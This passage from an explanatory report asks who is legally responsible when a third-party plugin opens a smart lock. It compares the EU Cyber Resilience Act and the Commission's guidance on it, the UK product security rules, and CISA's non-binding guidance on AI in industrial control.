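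The Act's introduction lists donations above a product's costs as a possible sign of commercial activity. The guidance is also more lenient about these donations, allowing them unless they amount to a price for the software. But only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, so developers who rely on the guidance take a small risk. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy adds that the Commission made no exemption from steward status for organisations that give only incidental support.

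Exempting free connectors leaves some households with no one required to fix a flaw. Yet a volunteer given a manufacturer's duties might stop publishing. It seems fairer to expect more of the lock maker, which earns money from the lock and can restrict the interface that all the connectors use.

### British rules and advice for industry

Regulations made in 2023 under the UK's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 have applied to consumer devices since 29 April 2024. They ban default passwords shared by many devices, and they require manufacturers to publish a contact for reporting security problems and state the minimum period for which they will provide security updates. A lock could meet all three requirements and still open for the parcel plugin, because the rules don't limit what other programs may do through the lock's interface.

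In December 2025, CISA and its partner agencies issued guidance on AI in industrial control that covers the whole system but is not binding. They advise operators to understand the risks of AI, decide whether a use is justified, assign responsibilities, provide human oversight, and make sure the system can fail safely. An industrial operator can use a contract to make its suppliers agree on who will investigate a fault, but a household usually has to accept each company's standard terms.

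| Document | Binding? | What it would offer the burgled owner |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Yes, in stages until December 2027 | Warnings now if a manufacturer finds an exploited flaw, and fixes for newer products later |
| Commission's guidance on the Act | No | A clearer idea of which companies have duties |
| UK product security rules | Yes | A contact for her complaint and a stated period for updates |
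| Guidance on AI in industrial control | No | Ideas that a careful manufacturer could adopt |

The closest official example to a home agent may be the smart thermostat that the Commission used to explain remote data processing in *CRA draft guidance* (March 2026). Authorities can't fine companies for breaking the Cyber Resilience Act's design or patching rules until those rules take effect in December 2027. The reporting duties had applied for less than a month by early October 2026. It will probably take a real case to settle whether a lock maker is legally responsible when someone else's plugin opens a door.
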